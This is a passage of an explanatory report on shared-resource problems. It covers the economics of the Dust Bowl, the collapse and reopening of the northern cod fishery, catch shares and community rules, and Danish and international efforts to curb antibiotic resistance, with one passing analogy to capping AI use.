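Erosion permanently lowered what the land could produce. In *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, Hornbeck (2009) compared counties in the same state with high, medium and low erosion, adjusting for earlier differences between them. Between 1930 and 1940, farmland value fell by 28% in high-erosion counties and 17% in medium-erosion counties, relative to low-erosion counties. If the low-erosion counties lost nothing, the total loss was $153 million in dollars of the time, equal to the value of all the farmland in an area the size of Oklahoma. Any losses in those counties would add to that total.

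Landowners might have limited the loss by turning damaged cropland into pasture or growing hay instead of wheat, but they made few such changes before the 1960s. Hornbeck estimated that adjustments in farming recovered only 14% to 28% of the initial cost, and less than 25% in the published version, Hornbeck (2012). Lack of credit may help explain why so little changed, because land use changed more in eroded counties that had more banks before the 1930s. Federal farm payments were not concentrated in the more eroded counties. People adjusted mainly by leaving, and population in the worst-hit counties kept falling relative to the others through the 1950s.

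Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, found a more hopeful response, in which breeders turned towards the damaged crops. He measured the share of each crop's land in badly eroded counties and counted the new varieties released before and after the disaster. Crops with high and low exposure had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards, the number of new varieties rose by about 18% for a crop with median exposure, and the change lasted long after the storms ended. It came largely without direct government support, since federal breeding programmes did not shift in the same way.

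The new seeds also helped some farmers more than others. Breeders responded to the total damage a crop had suffered, so a county gained most if its crops had also done badly elsewhere on the Plains. The counties that gained most suffered almost no long-run fall in land values from erosion. This is consistent with Hornbeck's finding of lasting losses on average, because other counties had less suitable seed to adopt. The benefit was greater where farms were large. Moscona found no sign that the new varieties raised productivity outside the Dust Bowl. Private inventors made up for part of the damage for some farmers, but only after the soil had eroded.

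### A parable with several morals

People have used the Dust Bowl to support very different arguments. In 1979 the historian Donald Worster published a book blaming it on capitalism, and Paul Bonnifield published one defending hard-working farmers against an intrusive federal government. Uekötter, who reviews these and later accounts, finds that the writers mostly ignored one another and that each group has shaped the story to suit its own concerns. In 2015 the French foreign minister cited the Dust Bowl to argue for action on climate change.

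Uekötter objects that such stories make most sense from a distance. Close up, conservation involved local compromises over rainfall, soil, prices and debt. The story of a nation that learned its lesson also does not fit what happened next, because the Southern Plains never became a model of careful land use. Helms notes that the wind erosion season of 1988–89 was the worst since the Soil Conservation Service began keeping records in 1954. In 2007 the region was still losing 6.2 tons of soil per acre to the wind each year, more than any other major farming region in the country.

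## Fisheries: stocks that fell while catches held up

Nobody owns a fish in the open sea until someone catches it. A Plains farmer who looked after his soil kept most of it, but a crew that leaves a cod in the water has no better claim to it the next day than any other crew. Governments have also counted fish and catches for decades, so fisheries are much better measured than the Dust Bowl, where the first national survey came after the damage.

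### The Gordon–Schaefer model

The economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer each published part of the standard model of an open-access fishery in 1954. FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains it with curves for revenue and cost, but the algebra is short. A stock of S tonnes grows each year by

rS(1 − S/K),

where K is the largest stock the waters can feed and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed, and slow again near K, when food runs short. The yearly catch is

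qES,

where E is fishing effort (days at sea, for example) and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. The stock stays level when the catch equals the growth. Under open access, new boats join as long as fishing is profitable and stop when profit reaches zero.

If r = 0.4, K = 1,000 tonnes and q = 0.001, with a price of 1 per tonne and a cost of 0.2 per unit of effort, one unit of effort lands fish worth 0.001 × S, where S is the stock in tonnes. That exceeds its cost only when the stock is above 200 tonnes, so boats keep arriving until the stock falls to 200. At that level the stock grows by 0.4 × 200 × 0.8 = 64 tonnes a year. Landing those 64 tonnes takes 320 units of effort, which cost 64, as much as the catch is worth, so nobody makes a profit.

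A single owner would fish less. When the stock S holds steady, the yearly profit is 0.4(S − 200)(1 − S/1,000), which is zero at 200 and 1,000 and highest halfway between them, at 600.

| Effort | Stock | Catch | Catch per unit of effort | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 750 | 75 | 0.75 | 20 | 55 |
| 160 (most profitable) | 600 | 96 | 0.60 | 32 | 64 |
| 200 (largest lasting catch) | 500 | 100 | 0.50 | 40 | 60 |
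| 320 (open access) | 200 | 64 | 0.20 | 64 | 0 |

Under open access, the fleet puts in twice the fishing effort it would under a single owner and lands a third less fish. Better equipment makes this worse. If new gear doubles q, fishing remains profitable until the stock falls to 100 tonnes, where the sustainable catch is only 36 tonnes.

The table describes fisheries that have settled, which can take many years. Suppose effort doubles overnight from 160 to 320, starting from the most profitable stock. The fleet lands 192 tonnes in the first year, up from 96. Landings then decline but stay above 96 tonnes for eight years, and by then the stock has halved. Anyone watching only the landings would think the fishery was doing better than before.

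### Catch rates as a gauge

The catch per unit of effort would have revealed the decline in that example. In the model it always equals q × S, so it halved along with the stock. Fisheries scientists have long used it as a convenient measure of abundance, since skippers record their catches and their time at sea anyway.

The measure works only if q stays the same, and q can rise for two reasons. The first is that boats improve. If better sonar doubles q while the stock falls from 600 tonnes to 300, each unit of effort still lands 0.6 tonnes. The second is that a shrinking population may gather on the best grounds, where skippers go to fish and the shoals stay as dense as ever.

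A research survey avoids much of this by trawling with the same gear every year at places chosen in advance, including places with few fish. But surveys are expensive, and a few unusual hauls can distort a year's result. In 2001 Harley, Myers and Dunn compared 297 series of commercial catch rates with research surveys of the same stocks and found that catch rates tended to stay high while the fish declined.

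### Northern cod before the closure

*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese et al., 2021) estimates that boats caught 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland from the early eighteenth century to the 1950s. Then large foreign trawlers arrived. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, of which Canadian boats landed only about 120,000. By 1978 the total catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

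In the early 1970s the fishing nations agreed on limits for the total catch, but set them so high that the fleets could not reach them. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and cut the foreign share. It aimed to rebuild the spawning stock (the weight of fish old enough to breed) to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. By 1983 government scientists believed the rebuilding had succeeded.

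The scientists had two main gauges of the cod stock, commercial catch rates and research surveys, and the two disagreed. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991), written by members of the department that made the estimates, describes the problem. Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but the surveys always indicated a smaller stock. The scientists had no grounds for trusting either source more, so they usually picked a stock size midway between the two. They later concluded that they had given the catch rates too much weight, because part of the increase came from a more efficient fleet. The offshore trawlers also did most of their fishing in winter, when cod mass together before and during spawning.

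In 1986 the survey found far more cod than in the two previous years. The scientists knew the stock could not have grown that fast, but they had reasons to doubt the earlier, lower figures. The water near the bottom had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish of species that were hardly fished. So the scientists let the high 1986 figure influence their next assessment, which put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes.

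By 1990, the estimate of the 1986 stock had fallen to 0.9 million tonnes, about 60% of the earlier estimate. A catch of 250,000 tonnes, typical of the period, would have been 17% of the stock under the earlier estimate but 28% under the later one. The stock had been declining since 1984, yet catches stayed between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year from 1982 to the end of the decade.

The scientists corrected their mistake in early 1989 and calculated that their usual rule implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which was supposed to keep the stock steady. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

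### How much the catch rates were to blame

Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, conclude that commercial catch rates can lead to dangerous overestimates of stock size and that governments should invest in surveys. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, tested this by re-estimating the stock from research surveys alone. He agrees that catch rates inflated the official figures in some years, but he found no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates follow stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

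The 1989 decision supports part of Shelton's doubt. The government had a better estimate by then but still allowed nearly twice the catch that the estimate implied. Misleading catch rates can explain why the warning came late, but not why the response was so weak.

The waters off Newfoundland also turned extremely cold around 1990, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. In the government's current model, natural deaths among adult cod peaked around 1992–94 at a rate that would kill about 92% of them within a year (an instantaneous rate of 2.5). Some of those deaths may have been unreported catches. But in the same model, fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did through most of the 1950s to the 1980s, so the stock was already depleted when conditions worsened.

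### A slow recovery and a lower bar

In the worked example, a stock of 200 tonnes left alone would regrow to 600 in about four and a half years. Northern cod took far longer. The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995. The government allowed small inshore fisheries in most years, though it closed one of them again in 2003. From 2004 on, fishing killed less than 5% of the adult cod each year. The stock grew strongly between 2010 and 2016, then stalled for lack of capelin. In the Gordon–Schaefer model r and K are fixed, but for northern cod they evidently changed.

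The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, after the government changed its definition of a stock in danger. Canada places each stock in a critical, cautious or healthy zone. Northern cod used to be in the critical zone when its spawning stock was below the 1980s average. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) replaced that threshold with 40% of the stock that would support the largest sustainable catch, as estimated by a new model. The old and new methods gave similar numbers of cod for 2021, but the stock was at about half the old threshold and already above the new one.

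In the table below, the last column is the spawning stock divided by the multiple.

| Assessment | Year estimated | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Multiple of the critical limit | Implied critical limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2021 | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
| New method, 2023 | 2021 | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| New method, 2024 | 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 |
| New method, 2026 | 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 |

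In 2025 the government set the start of the healthy zone at twice the critical limit, so it now begins at about 476,000 tonnes. *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025), from the conservation group Oceans North, objects that this threshold is well below the old limit for the critical zone. *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod*, a 2026 campaign fact sheet, makes the same objection and correctly calculates that today's stock would be at 0.69 of the old limit.

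The critics' other claim, that the cod had not really increased, was reasonable in 2025 but looks weaker now. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the spawning stock grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) had projected at least a 62% chance that the stock would shrink by 2027, even without fishing, but capelin did better than the scientists expected.

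Estimates for past years have also changed, even though this is one of the most closely studied fish stocks in the world. In 2024 the assessors put the 2022 spawning stock at 462,000 tonnes. In 2026, after dropping some doubtful tagging data, they lowered that estimate to 284,000 tonnes.

The limit on the total catch has risen from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 for the 2026–27 season. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* reserves 70% of this for inshore boats under 65 feet. VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) quotes the president of the fishers' union calling the increase very sustainable. The assessors, however, forecast a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if catches from all sources total about 64,000 tonnes a year, compared with 21% if fishing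 stops.

### Shifting baselines

In a short 1995 essay, the biologist Daniel Pauly described one reason why people accept depleted seas, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome" among fisheries scientists. Each generation treats the stock it saw at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with a smaller stock and treats that as normal. A loss of 90% over a century can then look like a series of modest declines, even if no one is careless or dishonest.

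Fishers' memories follow the same pattern. In a 2005 study, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many once-productive fishing sites. Old fishers' best daily catches of Gulf grouper were up to 25 times as large as young fishers'. Old people may exaggerate, and a long career offers more chances of an exceptional day, but neither seems likely to explain differences that large.

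Northern cod show how a baseline can shift inside a statistical model. The stock size that supports the largest catch depends on how many cod die of natural causes. If more cod starve, the model's estimate of how many the sea can support falls, and both the critical limit and the healthy zone move down. The government's scientists warn in the 2026 assessment that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve by more than the increase in fish justifies.

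The case for moving the limits is that the sea off Newfoundland may have permanently become less productive. If so, a target based on the 1980s may be unreachable, and a closed fishery would keep people out of work without bringing the old stock back. But nobody can yet tell a permanent change from a few bad decades. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) says the stock now has the largest spawning biomass of any cod stock in the world, but that compares it with other stocks that are depleted today. The model's record begins in 1954, just before the foreign trawlers came, while the catch records that Schijns and colleagues assembled go back five centuries.

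### Limits on the total catch

The simplest remedy for open access is a limit on what the whole fleet may land in a year. In the worked example, a limit of 96 tonnes would hold the stock at 600, but the limit does not stop new boats from joining. Catching 96 tonnes from that stock takes only 160 units of effort and leaves a profit of 64, which attracts more boats. Boats would keep joining until the fleet was spending 96 to land fish worth 96. The fleet would then be using 480 units of effort, three times what is needed to catch the 96 tonnes.

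The extra spending goes into catching fish faster. Everybody has to stop once the fleet reaches its limit, so each skipper tries to catch as much as possible before the others do. By the early 1990s, this race to fish had shortened the halibut season off Alaska to a few days a year. Crews went out in dangerous weather, and the catch reached the market all at once, so most of it had to be frozen. The halibut stock was reasonably safe, but fishers and buyers lost much of the benefit.

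To work, a limit on the total catch also needs an accurate estimate of the stock and a government willing to enforce it. The northern cod fishery had such limits for almost twenty years before it closed.

### Individual quotas

Another approach is to give each fisher a fixed share of the yearly limit, which they can catch at any time in the season and can often sell. As Josh Nowlis explains in a paper written as a master's student in economics at Stanford, fishers can then wait for good prices or safe weather, and the most productive can buy out the others. Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1995, and the season lengthened to about eight months. Because shares are worth more when the stock is healthy, their owners have a reason to support a low limit. They still have a reason to under-report their catch, or to throw small fish back dead and fill the quota with more valuable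 ones.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers collected catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had introduced individual quotas or similar shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed once its catch fell below 10% of its previous record. By 2003, the fisheries with shares were half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Catch shares "actually prevent collapse," Costello said in Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*.

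That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. Governments introduced quotas mainly in rich countries with good monitoring, often for valuable species, so the 121 fisheries might have done better even without them. Collapse is also defined by catches, which can be misleading. This definition misses a shrinking stock that still yields large catches, as northern cod did through the 1980s, and it can count a fishery as collapsed when a government has cut the catch sharply to rebuild the stock.

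To address the problem of selection, Isaksen and Richter (2019), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, compared changes in fisheries that adopted quotas with changes over the same years in fisheries that did not. They also looked for differences in adoption that came from outside influences rather than from the state of the fish. Both methods suggest that individual quotas lower the risk of collapse. The effect is larger when owners can sell their shares, when the country protects property well, and when the species is valuable and breeds quickly.

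Every fishery with individual quotas also has a limit on the total catch, and that limit might account for most of the quotas' apparent benefit. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) separated the two and found over-exploitation in 41% of stocks where managers only restricted effort (days at sea, for instance), 13% of those with a limit for the whole fleet, and 9% of those with individual quotas. Most of the difference is therefore associated with the overall limit. Individual quotas mainly kept catches closer to the limit from year to year, and neither system had a detectable effect on the amount of fish in the sea.

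There is therefore good evidence that individual quotas end the race to fish and fairly good evidence that they protect against collapse, but less evidence that they rebuild stocks. They also favor the first recipients, who get valuable shares for free, over later entrants, who have to buy them.

### Rules made by the fishers themselves

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed shared stocks without either private owners or orders from a central government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared cases that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. She listed eight conditions common to the lasting ones:

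- It is clear who may use the stock and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people put in matches what they get out.
- Most of those affected by the rules can help to change them.
- The people who monitor the stock and its use are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
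- The government accepts their right to organise.
- Where the stock is part of a larger system, local groups fit into larger ones.

One of her cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best sites for their nets. After about ten years of trial and error, the local cooperative had a system that worked. Each September the fishers listed everyone entitled to fish and the named fishing sites, which were far enough apart that one net did not block the fish from reaching the next. They drew lots for starting sites. Each day every boat moved one site east from September to January, and one site west from January to May, so all had an equal chance at the best sites as the fish migrated along the coast.

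The system needed almost no policing. A fisher who took a good site out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was, who had good reason to object. The fishers settled most quarrels in the coffee house.

The fishers at Alanya settled who fished where, but their rules did not limit the number of boats or the total catch. Ostrom rated the arrangement as fragile, partly for that reason. She had also drawn her conditions from cases whose outcomes she already knew, so they needed testing on others. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the conditions well supported, but researchers may be more likely to study successful communities. Rotation agreed in a coffee house, as at Alanya, would also hardly have worked among the dozen nations whose trawlers fished for northern cod in 1968.

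### Where stocks have recovered

The share of the world's fish stocks that are overfished grew from about 10% in 1974 to 35.5% in FAO's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks. The other 64.5% supplied 77% of the fish landed, because large fisheries tend to be better managed than small ones. FAO found about 93% of stocks at sustainable levels in the north-east Pacific, which includes Alaska, but only 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

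Hilborn and colleagues reported in 2020 that stocks with regular scientific assessments, which provide about half of the world's catch, were increasing on average. Where management was less developed, fleets caught about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half as abundant. Countries that can afford assessments differ in other ways too, but many stocks began to rise after governments had cut the catch, which supports the view that management helped.

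Those governments could make the cuts because most fish come ashore at a limited number of ports, where someone can weigh them. In Newfoundland, nobody directly measures the recreational catch, so assessors are less sure of the death rate among the fish. A cap on AI use would need a unit that is as easy to count as landed fish.

Governments also knew whom to restrict. The owner of a licensed boat can lose the licence, but Canada could do little about foreign trawlers until 1977, when it gained the right to decide who fished. Finally, the fish had to breed faster than they died once the boats stopped. For northern cod, that took a three-decade ban and a partial return of the capelin.

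## Antibiotic resistance: a cost created by justified treatment

No government could cut off antibiotics the way Canada closed its cod fishery, because patients with pneumonia or bloodstream infections would die. But treatment also favours the bacteria that can survive it, which makes the drug a little less useful to later patients.

About 43% of antibiotic prescriptions at US outpatient visits in 2015 were inappropriate or had no documented justification, according to an estimate cited in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2024). Stopping all of these would slow resistance, but the other 57% would still add to it. This is why antibiotic resistance is the closest historical match to a harm that arises from reasonable use.

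### How treatment selects for resistance

In a large population of bacteria, a few may already resist a drug because of a random mutation or a gene acquired from other bacteria. *Antibiotics and Animal Agriculture* (Anomaly, 2020) describes three ways bacteria survive a drug: they keep it out with a thick cell wall, break it down with enzymes, or pump it out. These abilities bring no advantage when no drug is present, and they may slow growth slightly. A drug gives resistant bacteria an advantage by killing their competitors.

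Suppose a patient's gut holds a billion bacteria of one species, and 1,000 of them are resistant. A course of antibiotics kills 99.999% of the susceptible ones. About 10,000 of those survive, along with all 1,000 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to one in eleven. When the population grows back to a billion, about 91 million are resistant. A second course would leave about 9,000 susceptible bacteria and 91 million resistant ones. If some of the survivors then reach the bladder and cause an infection, the drug will probably fail.

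The first course may have been correct, for instance because it cured a chest infection caused by another species. Most selection for resistance seems to happen in bacteria that the treatment wasn't aimed at. Tedijanto and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, for eight of nine common species in US outpatients, more than 80% of exposures to antibiotics occurred when doctors were treating something else. Bacteria that survive can then spread to other people. Bacteria also pass resistance genes to one another, often several at once on a small loop of DNA called a plasmid, so using one drug can select for resistance to another.

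The same pattern appears in studies of patients treated in general practice, which Costelloe and colleagues pooled in 2010. In the two months after a course of antibiotics, the odds that a patient's urinary bacteria were resistant were 2.5 times those of untreated patients. Over twelve months, the ratio was 1.33. The effect fades, and some of the harm falls on the patient who took the drug.

How much resistance a treatment adds depends on how people give it. DTU National Food Institute's *Antibiotic Use and Resistance in Danish Pig Production* (2026) states that any use in livestock increases resistance, but that the same amount selects for resistance more strongly when given in feed or water than when injected. Anomaly cites an argument by the economist David McAdams that, with rapid tests and drugs aimed at very few species, more use could in some cases reduce the advantage of resistant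 bacteria. For most present-day use, though, it is reasonable to assume that each course adds some unknown amount of resistance.

### Deaths caused by resistance and deaths associated with it

The most recent worldwide estimates come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which the Global Burden of Disease project published in 2024. It counts deaths in two ways. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to the drugs. Deaths associated with resistance are those that would not have happened if the resistant infections had never occurred.

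Suppose 1,000 people have a resistant infection and 200 of them die, but 150 would have died even if the drugs had worked. All 200 deaths are associated with resistance, and 50 are attributable to it.

| | Attributable to resistance | Associated with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| Forecast for 2050 | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

The associated deaths include the attributable ones, so adding the two columns would count some people twice. A 2014 British review projected that resistance could cause 10 million deaths a year by 2050, more than five times the new forecast of attributable deaths.

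Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by over 80% among people aged 70 and older. The researchers credit the fall to prevention of infections rather than more effective drugs. Over the same period, deaths attributable to resistance to carbapenems, antibiotics that hospitals use for severe infections, rose from 127,000 to 216,000 a year. Total deaths are therefore a poor measure of how well antibiotics still work, just as landings were a poor measure of the cod stock.

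All these figures rely heavily on statistical models. The researchers drew on 520 million records, but their data on sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, came from only 23 countries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects laboratory results on resistance. AMR Insights' *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) summarises WHO's latest surveillance report, in which about one in six bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to standard treatment, and about one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in more than 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations that WHO monitors. According to AMR Insights' *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), 104 countries sent data, but coverage is still thin in Africa and parts of Asia. Where laboratories are scarce,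 doctors tend to send samples from patients whose first treatment has failed, so the reported rates there may overstate resistance.

### How Denmark tracks use and resistance together

Denmark's DANMAP programme has measured antibiotic use and resistance in animals and people since 1995. According to *Summary DANMAP 2024* (Duarte, Pessoa and colleagues, 2025), pharmacies, vets and feed mills report what they supply for animals, and a national database has recorded every veterinary prescription since 2001. For people, the programme uses sales data from all healthcare providers.

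To measure resistance in animals, inspectors take samples from pigs, calves and chickens at slaughter and from meat in shops. This is sentinel surveillance, which means measuring regularly at a few chosen sites to spot a change in the whole population early. Laboratories grow *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, from the samples and test it against fifteen antibiotics. For people, DANMAP collects the results of all resistance tests that Danish hospital laboratories run.

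Analysts then compare the use of a drug in one group of animals with resistance to it, or to a related drug, in that group's bacteria. In 2024 the comparisons gave mixed results.

| Animals and drugs | Use in 2024 | Resistance in *E. coli*, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Young pigs, aminoglycosides | Slightly down after two years of increases | Gentamicin: 2% to 4% |
| Older pigs, macrolides | Up, as in the two previous years | Azithromycin: 3% to 4% |
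| Calves, florfenicol | Up | Chloramphenicol: sharply down |

The laboratories tested fewer than 200 *E. coli* samples per species that year, so the one-year increase from 2% to 4% means about four more resistant samples, which is weak evidence for or against a trend.

The harm that resistance in livestock does to people is also hard to estimate. According to the DTU fact sheet, resistance does reach people, sometimes directly, as with *Salmonella*. But DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) reports that researchers have looked since 2023 for bloodstream infections in Danes caused by one important type of resistant *E. coli* from animals and meat, and have found no clear evidence of them.

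### The ban on growth promoters

Danish farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics into feed to make the animals grow faster. One of these drugs, avoparcin, is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals use for severe infections. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 and virginiamycin in 1998, and the industry gave up the remaining growth promoters by the end of 1999. The European Union banned them all from 2006.

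In 2001 Aarestrup and colleagues reported on resistance to avoparcin and related drugs in *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can also infect hospital patients. In chickens, the resistant share fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, it stayed at around 20% for more than two years after the avoparcin ban and fell to 6% only after farmers also stopped feeding pigs another drug, tylosin. The genes for resistance to the two drugs were on the same plasmid, so tylosin use had kept both in circulation.

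An expert panel reported to WHO in 2003 that total antibiotic use in Danish animals had fallen by 54% between 1994 and 2001. The ban hardly affected the health of chickens. Newly weaned pigs had more diarrhoea, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat it, but the cost of producing a pig rose by only about 1%.

This is strong evidence that cutting use can reverse resistance, but cutting use does not always work. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotics, by 97% during the 1990s. Enne and colleagues found in 2001 that resistance to them in *E. coli* had nevertheless risen from 40% to 46%, probably because other drugs selected for the plasmids that carry it. EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026) reports a similar pattern in British farming, where multidrug-resistant *E. coli* had risen to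 29% of samples despite the long fall in antibiotic sales.

### Yellow cards for farms

The growth promoter ban removed a use that treated no disease. In 2010 Denmark also began to limit antibiotic treatment of sick pigs, through its yellow card scheme. If a farm's average use over nine months exceeds a threshold for its size, the authorities can order the farmer to reduce use below the threshold within another nine months. Since 2016 some drugs have counted for more than others. Fluoroquinolones and cephalosporins, which are critical for treating people, count ten times, and tetracyclines count one and a half times.

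The scheme is workable because few people control the supply. According to PIG-PARADIGM's *Impact for veterinarians, decision makers and authorities on veterinary regulation*, about 70 specialised vets prescribe all the antibiotics for some 30 million pigs a year. The scheme targets farms, though, and the DTU fact sheet suggests this is the right choice. The quarter of herds with the highest use receive six times as much antibiotic per kilogram of pig as the quarter with the lowest, and use varies widely even between herds that share a vet.

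Antibiotic use in pigs fell by roughly a quarter around the time the scheme began. Alban and colleagues found in 2013 that some signs of disease, such as chronic inflammation of the abdominal lining, became more common at slaughter, while others became rarer. The reduction in antibiotic use looks smaller over the longer run. Duarte and colleagues estimate that 3.7% of pigs were receiving antibiotics on an average day in 2010 and 3.3% in 2024.

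One reason for increased antibiotic use is the EU's June 2022 ban on the large doses of zinc oxide that farmers had long given newly weaned pigs to prevent diarrhoea. DTU National Food Institute's *EU ban on medicinal zinc for animals* (2023) describes how farmers turned to neomycin, an antibiotic that WHO considers critically important for people. Overall antibiotic use in herds of young pigs rose by about 5%, though two-fifths of the herds managed without an increase.

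Denmark missed its 2023 target for cutting antibiotic use in pigs and set a new one, a reduction of 8% by the end of 2027. *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (Dyrenes Beskyttelse, 2026), a press release from an animal welfare group, reports that use rose 2% in 2025 to 74.9 tonnes, the third increase in a row. The authorities have since changed the yellow card thresholds, which limit use on each farm, and *Tegn på markant fald i antibiotikaforbruget hos grise* (Bønløkke, 2026) reports a marked fall in the first half of 2026. The pig industry now expects to reach the 2027 target a year early (Bønløkke, 2026, *L&F Sektor for Gris*). The timing suggests that a limit on each farm works better than a national goal, but nine months of data is not enough to confirm this.

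Enforcement matters even with such detailed records. Ipsen (2026), in *Fødevarestyrelsen fandt regelbrud i 44 procent af kontrollerede grisebesætninger*, reports that inspectors found violations in 22 of 50 herds with high antibiotic use and penalised more than half of the pig vets they checked. The inspectors chose these herds for their high use, so the rate among all farms is presumably lower.

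### Letters to doctors who prescribe the most

A yellow card would be harder to justify for a doctor, whose patients may be sicker than average. England tried giving doctors information instead. Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) identified 1,581 general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. They randomly chose 791 to receive a letter in which England's Chief Medical Officer told the doctors that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics. The other 790 received no letter.

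Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter prescribed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients (adjusted for the mix of patients), compared with 131.3 in the others. That 3.3% reduction amounted to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions. Leaflets and posters urging patients to use fewer antibiotics, tested in the same trial, had no detectable effect.

The letters very likely caused the fall, because the trial used random assignment, and they cost almost nothing. But the effect was small. If the top fifth of practices write about a quarter of the country's prescriptions, a 3.3% cut there lowers the national total by less than 1%. The trial also did not measure resistance, or whether the prescriptions avoided were the unnecessary ones.

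Other trials of feedback have had mixed results. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested monthly emails that told US doctors whether they were among the "top performers" at avoiding needless antibiotics for coughs and colds. Needless prescribing fell from 20% of these visits to 4%, but it also fell from 24% to 13% among doctors who didn't get the emails. In Switzerland, Hemkens and colleagues (2017) sent quarterly feedback to half of 2,900 high-prescribing doctors for two years and found no overall reduction in prescribing.

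### Stewardship and reserve drugs

Stewardship means rules and habits, usually within a profession, that reserve a useful thing for the cases that need it. Hospitals practise it when they require a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics, or review each prescription after a few days. Davey and colleagues (2017) combined many trials of such measures and found that the share of patients treated according to guidelines rose from 43% to 58%, and courses became about two days shorter. Deaths, the main worry when hospitals use fewer antibiotics, did not increase.

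WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups to guide prescribing. Access drugs carry a lower risk of resistance and should be the usual first choice. Watch drugs carry a higher risk, and Reserve drugs are a last resort for infections that resist several other antibiotics. In Denmark, Access drugs made up 82% of human antibiotic use in 2024.

When doctors use less of one antibiotic, they may use more of another, which can increase resistance to it. Danish hospitals have steadily reduced their use of cephalosporins, carbapenems and fluoroquinolones, but for several years they increased their use of penicillins combined with a substance that blocks bacterial defences. Between 2019 and 2024, resistance to advanced cephalosporins in *E. coli* from serious infections fell from 6.9% to 6.5%, while resistance to one of the penicillin combinations rose from 5.5% to 6.5%.

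Reserving drugs also weakens the incentive to invent them. A company that develops an excellent new antibiotic may sell little of it, because doctors keep it for emergencies. Weldon and colleagues note that regulators approved only 12 new antibiotics between 2017 and 2021, and 10 of these belonged to classes to which bacteria already had some resistance.

### The UN's targets for 2030

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on resistance. Its members agreed to reduce associated deaths by 10% by 2030, from the 2019 baseline of 4.95 million, and to aim for drugs in the WHO's Access group to make up at least 70% of human antibiotic use worldwide. They also wanted 60% of countries to have funded national plans. For farming they promised only to "meaningfully reduce" use, after negotiators dropped a numerical target from an earlier draft.

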